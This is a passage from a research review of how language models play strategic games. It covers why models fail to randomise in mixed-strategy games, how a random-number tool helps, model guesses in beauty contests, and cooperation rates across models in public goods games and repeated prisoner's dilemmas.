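The sampled replies from the other models mostly show a different problem, which is that they work out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argue for one action. All 16 replies from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen did this, much as Haiku did in the Column replies described earlier. In one reply, Gemma said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

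This is defensible, because at equilibrium both actions earn the same on average, so a player who plays once loses nothing by picking either. Randomising only protects against an opponent who can predict the choice. In a large group of people, the frequencies can be close to equilibrium even if no one randomises, because people differ from one another.

Copies of one model don't differ in that way. When two copies of Gemma played Row with the same prompt at k = 4 or 8, they made the same choice at least 99 percent of the time, whereas equilibrium players would agree half the time. An opponent who has played one copy has a good idea of what the next will do. So the defence works for a single decision by a single agent, but fails when thousands of people use the same model to bargain or a simulation fills a market with copies of it.

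### Carrying out a mix that someone else has chosen

To isolate execution, Foster also used a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt told the model which probabilities to use, for example to choose J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. Foster tested nine such probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100. The model had nothing to work out, so any error must have come from execution or presentation.

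With reasoning on, the models chose the more likely letter instead of randomising. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so in every reply where the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, where exact randomising would give about 166. A player who always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly when told to, would miss the nine targets by 15.4 percentage points on average, and Gemini missed them by 15.5. Qwen missed by 18.4 points with reasoning and 9.1 without. People asked to predict random events tend to make the opposite mistake. They guess each event about as often as it occurs, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely one.

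Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in an earlier generation of models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a set probability and "0" otherwise, 100 times at each probability. The share of "1" answers jumped from almost none to almost all as the requested probability passed one half. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect, and seven other models behaved the same way.

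Yang and Zhang then offered pairs of words at exactly even odds and found strong preferences, such as "sun" over "moon". But when the instructions gave a word a 49 percent chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose it, however strongly it had preferred that word at 50 percent, so its word preferences affected the choice only when the odds were even.

Yang and Zhang also tested a matching pennies game in which the matching player wins or loses 1.50 dollars by playing heads and 1 dollar by playing tails. That player should play heads 40 percent of the time, since 1.5 × 0.4 = 1 × 0.6 leaves the opponent indifferent. The models could calculate this mix but did not play it. When they rewrote the game as a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, the models seldom looked for a mix. In one reply, Gemini reasoned that the incumbent would expect the start-up to pursue the 15-million-dollar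 prize and would block it, so the start-up should take the 10-million-dollar option. The business version described the incumbent's aims only in words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Still, the story seems to affect whether a model treats a situation as calling for randomness.

### Why token sampling does not supply the randomness

It may seem odd that a system that picks its words at random can't toss a coin. The difficulty is that the randomness applies to tokens, and its odds have to match the strategy. If a model gives options A and B scores s_A and s_B, then at temperature T

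$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(s_A - s_B)/T}.$$

A 70/30 mix requires the gap between the top two scores, divided by the temperature, to be ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this gap in GPT-4o on tasks of this kind and found values from 3.75 to over 16. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 mix needs a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2, and at that temperature the second option would appear about once in 1,100 answers.

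A higher temperature would be the wrong remedy, because it pushes two options towards even odds, whatever the right odds are. In Foster's game, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased how often Gemma chose Left at k = 8 from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the equilibrium of 12.5 percent. Gemma also gave unusable answers 13 percent of the time at a temperature of 2.

Step-by-step instructions don't solve the problem either. Suppose the prompt tells a model to think of a random number from 1 to 100 and choose A if it is 70 or less. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked for such a number, gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, so it would nearly always choose A. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. Nemotron's imagined draws in Foster's task weren't random either. About 82 percent of its replies contained phrases reporting the result of such a draw,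 yet it chose the more likely letter in all but 46 of 3,840 replies with unequal odds.

Assistant training seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability models put on the wrong answers, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The average rose from 0.20 in the base Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the instruction-tuned version, and it also rose in the Llama and Mistral models they compared. Even the base models failed on two of the five targets.

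### Averages that look random

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, which appears to contradict the results above. Foster's results at k = 2, where the game is ordinary matching pennies in different units, show how Affonso's finding and the earlier ones could both be true.

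At k = 2 the models almost always chose whichever action was listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its Row replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. Every reasoning model's share of Top was between 48.9 and 50.3 percent, which closely resembles equilibrium play, but the split was even because Top came first in half the prompts, not because the models randomised. Buchanan and Foster found the same position effect in choices between portfolios of equal value.

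Affonso's design allows the same thing to happen. Each game of matching pennies lasted 20 rounds, and the software listed the options in a new random order each round. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear to randomise perfectly, even though the randomness came from the software. For the group of games that includes matching pennies, Affonso recorded how often the two players' choices matched. This measure would not reveal the problem, because if one player's choices are evenly random, the rate averages one half whatever the other player does.

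Nine of the 25 models, including the strongest, also played only against pre-programmed opponents. If an opponent always plays the same action, the best reply is to exploit it every time, so a matching rate near one half would be a failure. Affonso's article does not report matching pennies shares for individual models or sort the choices by listing position. The artefact is therefore a possible but unproven explanation for that dataset. Even so, the reported result is not evidence that the models can randomise.

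Like order, action labels and the size of the base prize affected choices even though they were irrelevant. With reasoning off, Nemotron in Foster's game chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W, and Qwen chose an action 29 points less often under J than under F. When Gemma answered immediately as Column at k = 8, it chose Left in 21, 40 and 25 percent of replies for base prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars respectively, although multiplying every prize by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

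Reasoning removed most of the letter effects and limited the order effects mostly to cases where the model was indifferent. The main exception was Nemotron as Column, which chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of replies across all values of k. This would be expected of a player who assumes that Row is tossing a coin, because Left and Right then earn Column the same payoff.

Models that can see their past choices can also reach the right average without choosing at random. Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities, with their earlier choices in view. At even odds, five of the six moved to between 49 and 55 percent, but did so by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from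 a fair coin. Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction when they asked for several answers in one reply. At a requested 49 percent, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1".

This helps if only the totals matter. It is useless against an opponent who remembers the last round, because that opponent can predict the next move with near certainty. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) likewise reports play that matches equilibrium frequencies but remains exploitable from one round to the next.

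Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against one another. A win with rock paid 4 to the winner and 0 to the loser, other wins paid 3 and 1, and ties paid 2 each. In equilibrium, players choose rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. People and models both played each move about a third of the time. This is little evidence of whether they can find the equilibrium, because the sample prompt gives only the ranking of wins, ties and losses, and players have to learn the exact payoffs from feedback.

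In 36 of 90 human records and 63 of 126 model records, the next move depended on the result of the previous one. After a loss, many models switched to the move that their last one would have beaten, for instance from scissors to paper. People's habits varied more.

Zheng and colleagues then had the models play two simple bots, each of which followed its rule 80 percent of the time. The first bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of this bot on average, and people finished 2 ahead. The second bot switched after a win to the move that loses to the one it had just played, and repeated its move after a loss. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, while the models finished 6.4 behind.

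The models' habit after losing can explain both results. If a bot's rock beats a model's scissors, the model plays paper next. The first bot repeats rock and loses. The second switches to scissors, wins again, and can keep winning this way as long as the model keeps its habit. The models' success against the first bot therefore looks more like luck than adaptation. People did adapt, repeating their winning moves more often against the second bot. The figures are rough because each model played each bot only three times, and they may not describe current models because all six tested date from early 2025 or before.

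### What a random-number tool repairs

In a further treatment, Foster let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they did so almost every time, and their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size. The models can therefore turn a random number into a choice, but they can't generate the number themselves.

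The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to decide whether to use it and with what probabilities. The table gives, as percentages, each model's use of the tool at k = 4 and k = 8, its choices with the tool at k = 8, and the opponent's estimated gain over its equilibrium earnings across all the games.

| | Used tool | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
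|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | – | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 58.3 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 78.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 7 | 99.0 | 9.0 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62 | 73.7 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94 | 52.8 | 30.6 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

With the tool, only Haiku's play was statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium in both roles at k = 4 and 8. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but mostly ignored it once Row's prize grew. Nemotron used it nearly every time but still played Left far too often as Column, so it was randomising with the wrong probabilities. A source of random numbers can't correct either failure, because both models selected the wrong strategy. Some of the improvement may also come from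 being offered the tool, which hints to a model that randomising might be useful.

Foster estimated the opponent's gain by using half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate what that action would earn. For Haiku and Luna with the tool, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. Without the tool, Nemotron lost the most, because a predictable Column loses more than a predictable Row. An opponent who knows Row's move can earn at most 2u instead of 1.5u, while one who knows that Column will play Left at k = 8 earns 8u instead of 1.875u.

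These estimates assume a well-informed opponent, who has seen many replies to the same prompt and knows the order in which the prompt lists the actions. At k = 2, an opponent who didn't know the order would gain almost nothing, because shuffling the list would hide the model's habit. A developer who keeps the order fixed loses this protection.

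## Guessing games that require predicting other players

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The hard part is predicting how far ahead the other players will think, since the game requires no randomising and very little arithmetic.

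### Why the equilibrium guess loses

Even if everyone picked 100, the target would only be 66.7, so it makes no sense to guess higher than that. If all the players see this, nobody guesses above 66.7 and the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the ceiling to 29.6, then 19.8, and eventually to zero. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero.

People stop much sooner. In the level-k model, level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. The students in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, published in 1995, averaged about 37. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports almost the same average, 36.56, for the numbers players suggested to a teammate. An earlier experiment with the same method found an average of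 43.93, so the human benchmark depends partly on who is playing.

If the others average 37, two-thirds of that is about 25. In a group of 18, the best guess is slightly lower, about 24, because a player's own guess also counts towards the average. A player who guesses zero misses the target by about 23 and loses to anyone who guessed between 1 and 46. That player may have reasoned correctly from the false belief that everyone else would reason just as far.

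### What the models guessed

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama play in 16 settings recreated from five human experiments. Each model answered 50 times per setting, and the prompt described the opponents. The table gives average guesses in three of the 18-player settings. The second row shows the guess that would have come closest to the target against the original human players.

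| | Students of various subjects | First-year students | Game theory conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best guess against them | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Against Nagel's students, all five models guessed far below the human average. A low guess wins only if the target is also low, though Alekseenko and colleagues take the models' low guesses as a sign of greater sophistication. The two GPT models were the furthest from equilibrium but came within about 2 points of the best guess, while Llama, the closest to equilibrium, missed the best guess by 21 points.

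The models adjusted to descriptions of their opponents. In five comparisons, such as game theorists versus first-year students, or people with high versus low scores on a test of cognitive reflection, every model guessed lower against the group one would expect to reason further. Gemini, for example, averaged 0.4 against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers.

These adjustments weren't always accurate. Gemini and Llama guessed too low against the game theorists, who actually averaged 19. All five models also guessed higher against first-year students than against Nagel's mixed group, although the real first-year students had guessed lower.

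It is also unclear whether the models were predicting their opponents or imitating them, because they were told that they had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as their opponents. A model that guesses 0.7 when the game is set at a game theory conference might be predicting that game theorists choose very low numbers, or might be answering as a game theorist would.

Wording also mattered. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, a shift from level 2 to level 1.

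*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable score for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It enters the models in beauty contests against recorded human guesses and counts how often the models win. This score rewards a model for predicting people correctly, whereas a measure of distance from equilibrium would reward Llama's guess of 2.8.

### Too little reasoning or a false belief

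A guess alone doesn't show how far a player can reason. Someone who can reason all the way to zero but knows that people average 37 will guess about 24 and look like a level-2 player. Someone who guesses 50 may not have thought about the other players, or may expect them to average 75.

One way to tell these apart is to use the two-player version of the game, in which beliefs about the other player don't matter. The average is then the midpoint between the two guesses. Two-thirds of the midpoint is below the midpoint, so it is closer to the lower guess. The lower guess therefore always wins, and zero can never lose.

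All five of Alekseenko and colleagues' models missed that zero is safe against any opponent in the two-player game. Against a first-year student they averaged between 19 and 26, where people had averaged 36. GPT-4o classified the 500 explanations that the models gave in two-player games, and found none that pointed out that zero is safe. A false belief about the opponent can't excuse this, so it is a failure of reasoning. Some answers were zero anyway, and Llama averaged 0.9 against a conference-goer, but a model can reach zero by assuming that both players will play the equilibrium, without noticing that zero is safe whatever the opponent does.

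Another way is to tell the player what everyone else has chosen. Kader and Lee (2024) did this with six models as a preliminary check in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. All six responded appropriately, so they could do the arithmetic once they knew the other guesses.

In the main 11-player contest, against unknown opponents, the reasoning models (o1, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) went at least one to two levels deeper on average than GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet went deepest, well beyond typical human players. Kader and Lee attribute the gap to better strategic reasoning. That is plausible, but the models may also have made different assumptions about their opponents, since a low guess is a mistake against students but quite sensible against ten copies of o1.

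### What people expect of language models

People who play against models also have to predict what their opponents will guess. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing contest for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share of students guessing zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent.

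Part of the drop may be due to practice, because every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, the students had played several other versions before the contest against people. In those sessions the average fell by only 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The share of zeros still roughly tripled, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, though the increase was of borderline significance.

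Eleven students guessed zero against the models. Six explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and split the prize. Any shared number would have split it equally, so these four also seem to have recognised that zero is the one shared number nobody gains by deviating from.

The students were wrong about their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. The mistake didn't stop them from winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50. If a student guesses 0, for example, the average is 33.3 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Winning therefore doesn't prove that a player's belief about the others was correct.

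These models were already dated when the students played in April 2024, and the later models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed much lower. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what students expected from AI in 2024 than of how well people can predict today's models.

The students had trouble with the two-player game too. Only 6 of the 72 guessed zero in both versions they played, although 59 found the best guess when they could see eight opponents' numbers.

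### Size, temperature and tuning

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether changing a model's settings makes its guesses more human-like. The experiment used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. It combined six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five temperatures, two levels of quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision, here four or eight bits, to save memory), base and instruction-tuned versions, and three framings (neutral, cooperative and competitive). This gave 360 combinations, which Teo calls cells.

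The agents played a single beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game. In each round of the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Each player earns 32 tokens if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contribute, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in any one round, and backward induction extends this to all ten.

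The table summarises how each setting affected contributions in the public goods game.

| Change in setting | First round | Rounds 6–10 | Spread in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | No clear effect | Lower | Wider |
| Higher temperature | Higher | Slightly lower | Wider |
| Eight bits instead of four | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Instruction-tuned instead of base | Much higher | Higher | No clear effect |
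| Cooperative or competitive framing | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Teo concludes that tuning sets where a model starts, size sets how deeply it reasons, and temperature sets the amount of noise. But in the results, temperature also changed the trend over the ten rounds, by about as much as tuning did.

Surprisingly, framing had no overall effect, even though only the competitive prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings, which should have led them to contribute nothing. Competitive framing lowered the contributions of larger models and raised those of smaller ones, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The smaller models may not have understood the game.

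Teo reports that larger models guessed lower in the beauty contest, but this holds only after leaving out the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. The remaining four sizes fell in the expected order at three of the five temperatures, and at any one temperature this would happen by chance 1 time in 24. The Llama models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested are better evidence that size has an effect. Against Nagel's students, the models' average guesses were 53.0, 38.7, 42.5, 34.1 and 17.7 as size rose from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

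One exception in Teo's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged about 0.9 when stored in four bits, which looks like near-perfect equilibrium reasoning, but 44.5 when stored in eight bits. So a guess near zero can be a compression artefact, and quantisation is not always harmless even though it had no average effect on contributions. The other exception, the 32-billion-parameter model, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so the model may have taken two steps down from 100. On a scale that starts at 50, the same guess would not reach level 1.

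No combination of settings reproduced the spread of human play. Human guesses form one cluster around 22 to 33 and a smaller one around 50 and above, because some people think further ahead than others. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, and raising the temperature only scattered them more widely around those numbers. Pooling agents with different settings came closer to human play, with a relative spread of 0.179, compared with 0.109 for a single setting and 0.200 for people.

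### Contributions that do not decline

People usually begin a public goods game by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The language models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in a few conditions, all with the 3-billion-parameter model under competitive framing, but the steepest decline was only 0.63 tokens per round.

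Teo argues that contributions don't decline because the agents retrieve a level of play associated with that type of game and stick to it, without updating their beliefs as the game goes on. This explanation draws on a separate test, in which the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model could respond to others when told what they would contribute. For each extra token from the others, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 found in people who cooperate conditionally.

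Another possible explanation is that the agents in each group were copies of the same model with the same settings. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what it expects the others to give on average. If all four expect 10, they all give 10, and their correct predictions give them no reason to change. If one of them is instead a free rider who gives nothing, each of the other three sees the rest give 6.7 on average and cuts its own contribution to 8 in the next round. Human groups often include free riders. Contributions among identical agents may therefore stay flat because the agents' expectations are already correct, though this doesn't explain why contributions rose.

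The evidence on backward induction is also open to question. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80 percent chance of another round instead of a fixed end. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, unlike some newer models, which defect in the last round. Teo infers that the model recognises the type of game without reasoning back from its end. However, contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in the final round, so a model doesn't need backward induction to defect there, and a model that values the group's earnings would still contribute.

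Teo also let agents pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from another player. In human experiments, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, because free riders fear punishment. Among the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Several mid-sized models punished the most generous players most, sometimes from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate against.

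### Inferring depth from choices

Jia and colleagues estimated depth of reasoning from each model's choices in 13 games, each played 30 times. They assumed that players' levels of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ and that higher-level players respond more sharply to payoffs. For each game, they found the τ and scaling factor that best fit the observed choice frequencies.

The results vary too much between games to represent a general ability. The estimated reasoning depth for o1 was 4.74 steps in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern, with 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the mixed-motive game. It is unlikely that o1 reasons almost five steps ahead in one simple game and not at all in another, so its low score more likely reflects a preference for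 cooperation.

Another problem is that, in a symmetric game with two actions, the method has to estimate both τ and the scaling factor from a single frequency, such as 21 choices of the first action in 30 answers. Deeper reasoning with weak sensitivity to payoffs can produce the same frequency as shallower reasoning with strong sensitivity.

Even without noise, one action can fit several levels of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim a share of a pool and get nothing if their claims total more than the pool. Suppose the pool is 10 coins and a level-0 player, who doesn't reason strategically, claims 7. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining 3. A level-2 player expects a claim of 3 and claims 7, the same as the level-0 player.

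Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a different action at each level, up to the deepest level they test. In one of their games, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number or 8 if it is exactly 1 below. Level 0 chooses 70, level 1 chooses 68, level 2 chooses 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Each number in this sequence identifies one level, but a model could still produce these numbers by repeatedly subtracting 2, without reasoning about the opponent's choice.

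To prevent this, they designed Ring 11–20, a game for five players arranged in a ring. Each player picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount, plus a bonus of 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, or 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. The best choices at successive levels of reasoning begin 20, 17, 14, 11, and a model that had only spotted the pattern would continue with 8. But if both neighbours choose 11, the best choice is 18, which earns 21, while 8 earns 18 and 20 earns 20.

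Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and told them the opponent's level so the models didn't have to guess how rational the opponent was. In Ring 11–20, Qwen and DeepSeek chose correctly about 86 percent of the time, Gemma 71 percent and Sonnet 41 percent. Sonnet's answer was within one level of the correct one 98 percent of the time. Its individual steps were usually correct, but it tended to stop one step early.

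Sonnet may have fallen one level short because it misinterpreted the numbers in the prompts, rather than because it reached a limit on its depth of reasoning. The prompts described opponents up to level 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and by number from level 4 upwards, which is where Sonnet began to fall short.

In another version, the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct if it was the best reply to the choice an opponent of that level would make without noise. Accuracy stayed between 80 and 91 percent in the 50-to-70 game but fell below 3 percent in a bargaining game where two players divide 20. In that game, players whose demands add up to 20 or less get what they asked for. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less receives 80 percent of that demand and the other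 gets nothing.

But the simulated opponents were noisy, and the best reply to a noisy opponent can be quite different from the best reply to a noiseless one. Even with the least noise that Zhang and Sarkar used, a level-1 opponent in the bargaining game demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time and often demands less. Demanding 18, which the test counts as correct, earns about 5.9 on average against this opponent, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5. A model that accounted for the noise would therefore score zero on the test, even though it would earn more than a model that passed.

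## Repeated games of cooperation across many models

Players in a repeated game can learn about each other from earlier rounds and reward or punish each other for what they did. This makes cooperation harder to interpret than in a one-shot game, because a selfish player may cooperate in round 3 to get cooperation in round 4, while a generous player may cooperate without expecting anything back.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

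In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games. These models are long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers copied the design.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, players earned 8 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 10. GPT-4 scored well, but it never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. When the researchers told it in advance what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points. It became more likely to cooperate again after a defection when they mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

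GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. If both choose football, one player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. The payoffs swap if both choose ballet, and both players get nothing if their choices differ. People often take turns. Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, compared with 85 for taking turns.

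When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards. When Akata and colleagues asked for this prediction before each choice, GPT-4 also began taking turns from round 5. So it could predict the program's moves, but it didn't act on its predictions unless prompted to make them before choosing. In games between GPT-4 and 195 people, the same prompt raised the people's scores in the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but had no detectable effect on their scores.

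Other models behaved differently. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people, while Llama 3 was exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and found them willing to retaliate but also to forgive. Some models had trouble taking turns for longer than others. In the Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 ended close to perfect coordination, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

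### Twenty-five models in ten cooperation games

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the broadest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers across 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games concern cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a shared restaurant bill. The table gives percentage cooperation rates for seven of the models.

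| | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
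| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest rate in the full set and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference, but that ratio depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's near-zero rate and would be about 11-fold without that model. The range of 70 percentage points is a better summary, and it is large. Affonso contrasts it with the models' similar scores in coordination and competition.

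Affonso compares the models with a human cooperation rate of about 37 percent. That rate comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the models' rates pool ten different games, most of them repeated. The comparison is therefore only a rough guide to which models cooperate more than people do.

The models are also hard to compare with one another because they did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, against themselves and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models played only against the programs, with one trial of each combination. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its opponents cooperate more.

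Affonso's figures allow a rough estimate of how much opponents' behavior affects a model's cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, their responses to cooperation and defection imply that Opus would have cooperated about 49 percent of the time and Haiku about 37 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This overcorrects somewhat, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperative player, so Opus's opponents were more cooperative partly because Opus was. Still, the difference between Anthropic's large and small models is probably a good deal smaller than the raw gap suggests.

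### Reciprocators and grudge-holders

The two middle columns of the table show conditional cooperation, or how often a model cooperates after its opponent has cooperated and after its opponent has defected. Affonso uses them to sort the models into types. "Strict reciprocators", including all the Claude models, usually return cooperation and seldom cooperate after a defection. "Grudge-holders", the Gemini 3 models, also return cooperation but almost never cooperate after a defection. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, hardly respond to what the opponent does.

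The difference between the first two types is very small. Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 forgave even fewer but counts as a strict reciprocator. More importantly, the measure can't identify a grudge, because a tit-for-tat player also never cooperates straight after a defection. A grudge-holder keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating, which Akata and colleagues tested with a program that defected once.

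Gemini 3 Pro's rate of returning cooperation is also lower partly because it always defected in round 10, the last round, whatever the opponent had done in round 9. Excluding that round would raise its rate from 77.5 percent to roughly 87 percent, not far below that of Opus.

One model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2 percent of rounds) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3 percent). An opponent that noticed this pattern would learn to defect.

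### What happens in the last round

The prompts in these games specified ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round. People typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

Affonso finds three patterns of cooperation. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 but in none of them in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any point. Several models fall between these patterns. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate halved in the last round, and GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro.

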